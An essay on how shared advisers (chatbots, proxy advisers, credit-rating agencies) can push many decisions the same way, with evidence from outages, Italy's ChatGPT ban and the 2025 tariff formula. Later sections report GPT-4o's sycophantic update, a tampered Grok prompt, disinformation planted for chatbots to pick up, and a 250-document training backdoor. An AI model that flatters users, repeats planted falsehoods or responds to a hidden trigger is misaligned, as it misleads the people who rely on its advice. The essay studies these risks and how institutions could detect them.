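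Outages can reveal AI's influence only on decisions that need a chatbot at that moment. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 AI outages, compares them with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. New trading programs stalled during outages, but programs already running continued as before. Similarly, an investor who chose a strategy with ChatGPT in March will still follow it during a June outage. If shared advice affects decisions mainly through strategies and habits, outage studies will underestimate its effect.

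### Italy's month without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023 (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024), after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that during the ban, analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. To test whether AI had made forecasts more alike, a study would also need to check whether the Italian analysts' remaining forecasts moved further apart.

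The findings on market quality from the ban conflict with those from the outages. In an earlier draft, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu and colleagues reported that the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened during the ban. Xiaoxue He found that this gap narrowed in the United States during outages. One possible reason is that a two-hour outage briefly removes some well-informed traders, which makes trading safer for everyone else, while a month without the tool leaves the whole market less informed.

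Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov used account data to study Italian investors. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, Italy's ChatGPT ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, without changing their returns. The correlation seems to be between the stocks within each person's portfolio. If so, ChatGPT had been helping people diversify, but the result doesn't show whether different people's portfolios had become more alike.

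Even a national ban may not stop people from using the tool for long. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, perhaps because they switched to other tools or got around the ban.

### Slower changes among investors and analysts

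*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that retail investors have traded more like professionals since late 2022, especially around companies' quarterly earnings calls. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises related evidence on how closely trades match an AI's reading of company news. Before ChatGPT, short sellers, who profit when a share falls, traded in line with the AI's reading, and retail investors did not. Afterwards, retail investors moved towards that reading and short sellers moved away from it. Retail investors may have come to trade more like professionals simply because they were better informed.

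The market can also influence a chatbot's answers. Ecker and colleagues analysed more than 1.7 million questions about stocks that investors put to a Chinese AI platform, according to HEC Paris. The tone of the answers matched the same day's share prices. Fan Wu, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the AI mostly reflects existing market sentiment, though people who trust its answers might act on them and push a price up.

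Some studies infer AI use from trades, which makes them unsuitable for this question. *Generative AI and Asset Management* treats a hedge fund as more reliant on AI if its trades track information that ChatGPT extracts from companies' calls with investors. A fund manager who drew the same conclusions from those calls without using ChatGPT would look like a ChatGPT user.

Research on professional analysts has mostly measured accuracy and output, not how similar their forecasts are. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that forecasts became less accurate after analysts adopted an AI platform from the data company FactSet. Research on brokers' wider spending on AI linked it to better and bolder forecasts, whereas herding would make forecasts less bold. Analysts whose employers buy similar data feeds make more similar forecasts, so a study of whether chatbots have the same effect would need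 to compare analysts who have the same data and differ only in their use of AI.

### What financial supervisors have warned of and measured

Xiaoxue He lists several bodies that warned about this risk between 2023 and 2025, including the European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England. In May 2024, the European Central Bank wrote that if many investors interpret information with similar models that have the same biases, their conclusions could become distorted in the same way and lead to herd behaviour or bubbles (quoted in GABV's *Irrational intelligence*).

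They have published far fewer measurements of whether this is happening. The Financial Stability Board cited Lin and colleagues' outage study as an example of how to measure AI's effect on price swings, Lin told Chong. The study measured trading volume and prices, not whether investors made the same trades.

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a classic trading experiment with AI models as the traders. Each trader receives private information and can also see what earlier traders did. The models ignored their own information to follow or oppose the trend in at most 5% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. This is reassuring about imitation, but models can give correlated advice without imitating each other.

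Evidence from normal times may also be a poor guide to a crisis. Sabkha and Jbir (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, associate wider AI adoption with less financial stress in normal times but stronger herding when markets are under strain. As in 2020, it is hard to tell how much of the herding is due to AI, because a crisis also gives every investor the same news at once.

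### The 2025 tariff formula

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on imports from most countries. Within hours, outsiders worked out how the White House had calculated the rates. For each country, it had divided the US trade deficit in goods by US imports from that country and then halved the result, with a minimum of 10%. The United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024 and had a deficit of about $295 billion. The deficit was therefore about 67% of imports, and half of that is roughly the 34% tariff Trump announced.

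The US Trade Representative's office published a more complicated version with two extra terms, one for how strongly imports respond to prices and one for how much of a tariff reaches import prices. The office set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so they cancel out.

People on social media soon noticed that chatbots suggested much the same method. The technology site The Verge then asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would eliminate the trade deficit with each country. All four based their answer on dividing the deficit by imports, though the details varied.

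This is a clear example of four companies' models giving similar policy advice, but it is weak evidence that any official asked one. The question already contained much of the answer, because there are few obvious ways to base a simple tariff on each country's deficit other than dividing the deficit by the amount of trade. People also asked the question after the announcement, when they knew what they were looking for.

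The match is stronger evidence that officials asked a chatbot if they were unlikely to choose the formula without one. Suppose there was a 20% chance that they would ask a chatbot, and an 80% chance that they would choose this formula if they did. If they had a 40% chance of choosing it without a chatbot, the match raises the probability that they asked one from 20% to 33%. If that chance was only 4%, the probability rises to 83%. The Washington Post reported that the formula resembled a method that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term, which makes a purely human origin more likely.

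An odd detail would be a better clue to AI involvement, just as 42 is a better clue than a sensible choice of method. The figure of 0.25 may be such a detail. The Trade Representative's office cited research co-written by the economist Brent Neiman, but he objected that his results implied a value of about 0.95. If chatbots had regularly suggested 0.25 before the announcement, the case for AI involvement would be much stronger.

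Proving that officials got the formula from a chatbot would require records from before 2 April. The most useful would be a saved conversation in which an official asked for a method and received this formula, together with dated drafts in which the formula first appears afterward. Emails or testimony could show what other options officials were considering. A conversation from after they had chosen the formula would show only that someone used a chatbot to check or explain it.

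Even that proof would show only that a chatbot influenced one government. It would be a case of correlated advice if, for example, trade ministries in several countries had separately asked chatbots how to respond and all adopted the same flawed formula.

### The same mistake in separate places

There seems to be no public record of separate organisations acting on the same wrong answer from a model. The closest cases involve the same kind of mistake, citing sources that do not exist. Courts in many countries have caught lawyers citing cases that chatbots invented. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with invented references, and journalists found nonexistent references in a health-workforce plan the firm had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. But the invented sources differed, and neither the court cases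 nor the Deloitte reports show several organisations making the same wrong decision because of them.

Burtch found something closer to a shared failure in the Kaggle contests. During a contest, Kaggle publishes each entry's score on one part of the test data. It bases the final ranking on another part that contestants can't see. Scores fell further from the first part to the second in contests where the entries were more alike, which suggests that many contestants had fitted their programs too closely to the same visible data. Burtch treats this as an association, since some contests may simply produce both similar entries and larger falls.

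Shared mistakes may be more common than the public record suggests, because each organisation sees only its own mistakes and auditors usually examine one organisation at a time. Invented references could help auditors find them. If the same nonexistent study appeared in reports from two cities with no contact, their treasurers could not have learned of it from the news or a training course.

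## Earlier shared advisers and what AI changes

Shareholder votes leave a kind of record that chatbot advice doesn't. American mutual funds must disclose how they vote, and proxy advisers' recommendations often become public. Researchers can therefore compare the advice a fund received with its vote, and measure how much a shared adviser influenced decisions before chatbots existed.

### How far a recommendation moves votes

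Two firms dominate the proxy advisory business. In 2021, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) had 48% of the market and Glass Lewis 42%, measured by the assets of the funds they advised, according to Shu's *The proxy advisory industry*. Funds tend to vote as these firms recommend, but that alone is weak evidence that the advice changes votes, because a pay plan bad enough for ISS to oppose might have lost votes anyway.

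Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, avoided this problem by comparing similar companies that ISS treated differently. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked closely at a company's executive pay only if its returns to shareholders were below the median for its industry. Companies just below the median were otherwise much like those just above it, but ISS opposed the pay plans of 25% of the companies just below and 10% of those just above. A drop in shareholder support at the median should therefore be due to the recommendations. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support by 25 percentage points. Since only 15 more companies in every 100 received one, this implies that average support fell by just under 4 points at the median. Support did not change abruptly there in samples where ISS had not applied the rule.

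The estimate covers one kind of vote, in two years, at companies near the median, and Malenko (2016) warns against generalizing too far from it. But simple comparisons give a similar figure. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) cites data on 713 institutions, whose support for pay plans was 95.3% when ISS supported them and 67.6% when ISS opposed them. Estimates that adjust for what investors already knew about each company have been as low as 6% to 10% of votes.

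Shu compared funds voting on the same proposal. When ISS opposed a director, its clients were 20 points more likely than other funds to vote against that director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points. Convenience seems to explain some of this influence. Among funds that subscribed to both advisers, those using ISS's voting software agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those using Glass Lewis's software agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often, though some may have picked the software of the adviser they already preferred.

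Lux and colleagues put more trust in a comparison with individual shareholders, who mostly do not see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed a proposal, support was 50.7 points lower among institutions but only 1.8 points lower among individuals. That gap probably overstates ISS's influence, because many individuals may back management without reading the proposal.

Small investors follow the advice most closely. Shu (2020) reports in *Proxy Advice Industry and Its Growing Influence* that the share of ISS's clients that followed its advice blindly rose from 12% in 2006 to 23% in 2017. Lux and colleagues cite a count of 114 institutions, managing about $5 trillion, that agreed with one of the two advisers at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. About 95% of ballot items are uncontroversial, so even these institutions could have rejected the advice on up to one in ten contentious items. BlackRock, Vanguard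 and State Street, which cast about a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies, reject the advice much more often.

The advice is also less uniform than critics usually assume. Using Glass Lewis's records, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) that about 80% of funds had a custom voting policy. These funds set rules in advance, such as supporting more environmental proposals, and Glass Lewis applies them to each ballot. The custom recommendations differed from the standard ones on more than 20% of ballots. Funds often submit the recommended votes automatically, so a vote against the standard advice doesn't show that anyone at the fund studied the question.

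### How investors and regulators responded

American regulators encouraged this dependence before they tried to reduce it. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required investment managers to adopt policies for voting in their clients' interests. Buying voting recommendations was the cheapest way to handle thousands of ballots. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), the SEC official who oversees investment managers, concedes that the agency's past actions may have led managers to treat proxy advice as legal protection.

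The SEC restricted proxy advisers in 2020 and withdrew most of the restrictions in 2022. President Trump ordered another review in December 2025. The Federal Trade Commission has been investigating whether the two firms' dominance harms competition (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Shareholder Engagement*, 2026). The Justice Department has withdrawn a 1987 letter that said it would not act against ISS (Law360, *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*). On 2 December 2026, the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which confirms that managers and clients can agree not to vote at all. The next day, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*,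 2026).

JPMorgan's asset management business has replaced outside proxy advisers with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, for shareholder votes at American companies, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. Wells Fargo has made a similar change, and Glass Lewis will issue only customised advice from 2027. The SEC's Daly has called AI tools a "compelling opportunity" for managers who have many ballots to cast, but warned against letting the tools replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026)).

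Votes may become more varied as a result. But if many managers build their voting tools on the same language model, they will have replaced one shared adviser with another, and outsiders may find the new one harder to see than ISS, whose recommendations appear in newspapers.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a larger and more damaging influence. A rating is an opinion about how likely a bond is to pay what it promises. Before 2008, three agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) supplied nearly all the ratings that investors used.

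Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer absorbed the first losses, so the top layer would pay in full unless very many borrowers defaulted around the same time. Whether that layer deserved the highest rating, AAA, depended largely on how strongly the defaults were linked.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the top layer loses money in fewer than one in a thousand pools. Now suppose house prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling nationwide. Each loan has a 37% chance of default if they fall and a 7% chance if they don't. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the top layer now loses money about one time in ten.

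The agencies badly underestimated this link. The official American inquiry into the crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. A pension fund, a bank and an insurer could own different AAA securities and still depend on the same assumption about house prices. Their portfolios looked diversified because the lists of holdings did not show the error that the ratings shared.

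Regulation spread the error further. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds' rules allowed them to buy little else. When the ratings fell, many holders had to sell at once, which pushed prices down for all of them. Having three agencies did not help much, because all three made much the same mistake, and the sellers of the securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more lenient agency. In 2010, two years after the crash, Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

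### What limited the earlier advisers

Each of these advisers worked in one field. An error in a mortgage rating could ruin a bank but could not change a doctor's prescription. Doctors, judges and city treasurers may all consult the same language model, so an error in it could affect several fields. But a model's leaning in one field doesn't always appear in others. For example, Wynes and colleagues found a clear preference for existing plans in policy advice but not in household advice.

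Other people could also see the earlier advice and answer it. Proxy advisers' full reports go only to subscribers, but the media or a party to the dispute often publish the recommendations, as *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) explains. In 2024, Glass Lewis opposed a plan by the medical company AtriCure to limit its officers' legal liability. AtriCure published a rebuttal before the vote, and ISS recommended the plan on the same facts. Shareholders could read the objection and knew that the advisers disagreed. But if a chatbot advises a hundred treasurers against a road levy, the road builders' association can't rebut the advice because it doesn't know the advice exists.

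Outsiders can also check an adviser's consistency when its rules are published. In ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor?*, Souther and Lee gave a language model ISS's voting guidelines and the text of more than 5,000 shareholder proposals, and its recommendations matched ISS's 74% of the time. When a company had hired a governance consultant, ISS was more likely to oppose a proposal that the model supported. That doesn't prove that anyone bought a favourable recommendation, but regulators can use the pattern to decide which recommendations to investigate. The check is becoming harder, because the share of guidelines that ISS applied "case by case" rose from under 15% in 2010 to nearly 45% in 2021.

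For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before any user types. In November 2025, Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Readers learn less from these instructions than from ISS's guidelines, because most of a model's leanings come from training.

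A treasurer has more chatbots to choose from than a fund has proxy advisers. As with the rating agencies, the wider choice helps only if the rivals make different mistakes.

AI also changes how advice is customised. A fund with a custom policy wrote the rules that make its advice different, so it knows roughly where it departs from the standard. A chatbot adjusts its answer to whatever the user happens to mention. This tailoring can hide a shared leaning even when it does little to reduce it. Two treasurers who compared their answers would see different figures, reasons and wording, and might not notice that both answers favoured waiting.

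### Two updates that changed the advice

ISS publishes its guidelines every year, so clients can learn of changes in advance. But a chatbot's developer can change the advice for all its users at any time. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing its GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That figure is the most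 people the update could have reached in a week and does not measure how many took bad advice.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. The update combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It did not announce them in advance because it expected them to be subtle.

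This incident shows how quickly an update can spread, but a sycophantic model agrees with each user's own view, so its advice to different users may have become less alike. The fault was also easy to notice, because a person can recognise flattery in a single conversation. A treasurer, however, could not tell from one answer that the chatbot had started to recommend waiting 70 times out of 100 instead of 60.

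The second incident involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for the version that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked only about a baseball player's statistics (404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025)).

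The behaviour stopped within hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining it, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company then said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025)).

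Unlike OpenAI's mistake, the instruction to Grok was a deliberate attempt to give many people the same message. It failed because it affected replies to unrelated questions and because those replies were public, so thousands of people could compare them. The same instruction might have lasted much longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa in private conversations.

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's instructions, but this helps outsiders only if the published copy is complete. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks that July, xAI partly blamed an instruction not to worry about offending people. The programmer Simon Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published versions.

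### Material planted by outsiders

People outside the company can also try to change a model's answers, by publishing text that might end up in its training data or web search results. The best-known suspected case is Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian claims in enormous volume but has very few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests.

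Some of NewsGuard's prompts took the false claim for granted or asked for an article promoting it, which makes repetition more likely. A chatbot could also have picked up the claim elsewhere. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) asked four chatbots more ordinary questions and found that only about 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% cited a Pravda site. The chatbots cited these sites mainly when answering obscure questions that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in available information explain the problem better than successful manipulation of the models does.

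A small amount of planted text can still affect training. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. No other text in the training data linked that phrase to a different response. But a vast amount of other writing discusses questions such as whether cities should borrow, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could change a model's answer to one of them.

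Planted material is therefore a bigger threat on narrow or new questions. A treasurer who asks whether to borrow at all is fairly well protected, but one who asks about a type of bond introduced last month may get an answer based mostly on the seller's web pages. Switching to another company's chatbot won't necessarily help, because it may find the same pages.

### Who can steer a shared leaning

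The developer has the most direct control over its own model and can test thousands of answers before release. An employee with access to the model's instructions has some of the same control, as the Grok incident showed. But controlling users' decisions also requires predicting what a change to the model will do. OpenAI failed to predict how a combination of its own changes would affect its model's tone, and effects on users' choices are harder to predict.

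Governments and large customers can put pressure on AI developers, and proxy advisers offer a precedent. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) describes recommendations from ISS and Glass Lewis as apparently slanted towards outcomes that socially responsible investors favour. After the Trump administration attacked diversity and environmental policies, both firms pared back their guidelines on those subjects, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports. The trade publication IPE quotes an advisory firm's view that political and legal pressure may partly explain the low support for sustainability proposals in 2025. Investors' own views were also changing, and Shu found that proxy advisers tend to adjust when many investors disagree with them. But a government that wants to move thousands of votes needs to persuade only two companies, and the chatbot market does not have many more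 major suppliers.

As far as anyone knows, nobody chose the leanings that models from different companies share. For example, no company had an obvious reason to train its chatbot to prefer existing plans. One company could reduce that leaning in its own model, but other companies' models would still have it. Someone could not easily strengthen or reverse the leaning across the market, but they could exploit it by presenting their proposal as the existing plan.

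That division can shift once a company has measured an unintended leaning in its model and knows how to reduce it, because leaving it there is then a decision.

### What institutions would need to see

Defenders of shared advice can point out that institutions adapted to the earlier advisers. The largest funds hired their own analysts, most Glass Lewis clients wrote their own voting rules, and regulators stopped building credit ratings into the law. There is no obvious reason why city councils and hospitals could not similarly learn to give less weight to chatbots' advice.

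The precedents also show how long it can take to measure the effects of shared advice. ISS opened in 1985, and Malenko and Shen's estimate appeared in 2016. Investors learned how bad the mortgage ratings were by losing money on them. In both cases, people could eventually compare the advice with the vote or the default and measure the mistake. Chatbot users mostly cannot do this, because neither the advice nor its role in a decision is recorded.

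A treasurers' association could fill part of this gap cheaply by asking each major chatbot the same set of borrowing questions every month. If an update raised the share of answers that recommend waiting from 60% to 70%, the association would need about 360 answers from before the update and 360 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would have to start collecting answers before the update, since the old version may not be available afterwards. After the April incident, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and the association could use those announcements to decide when to check for a change.

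Testing the chatbot shows only what it recommends. Finding out what treasurers do with its advice would require councils to note in their papers which model an official consulted, the date and the question asked. Auditors could then check whether cities that used the same version made similar choices, as researchers do with proxy advisers' clients.

Developers could measure the effect more precisely. OpenAI already tests updates on a small number of users before releasing them to everyone, to find out which version people prefer. If it chooses those users at random, they differ from the rest only in the advice they receive, which is an even cleaner comparison than the one at ISS's cutoff. A city or hospital system that agreed to share its later decisions could use the same tests to find out whether the new version had changed them.

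With such results, institutions could discount only the advice that is skewed, and by the right amount. If the association knew that an update had made a chatbot ten percentage points more likely to recommend waiting, it could tell its members that day. A general warning to be sceptical of AI would lead members to discount the chatbot's good forecasts along with its bad ones.
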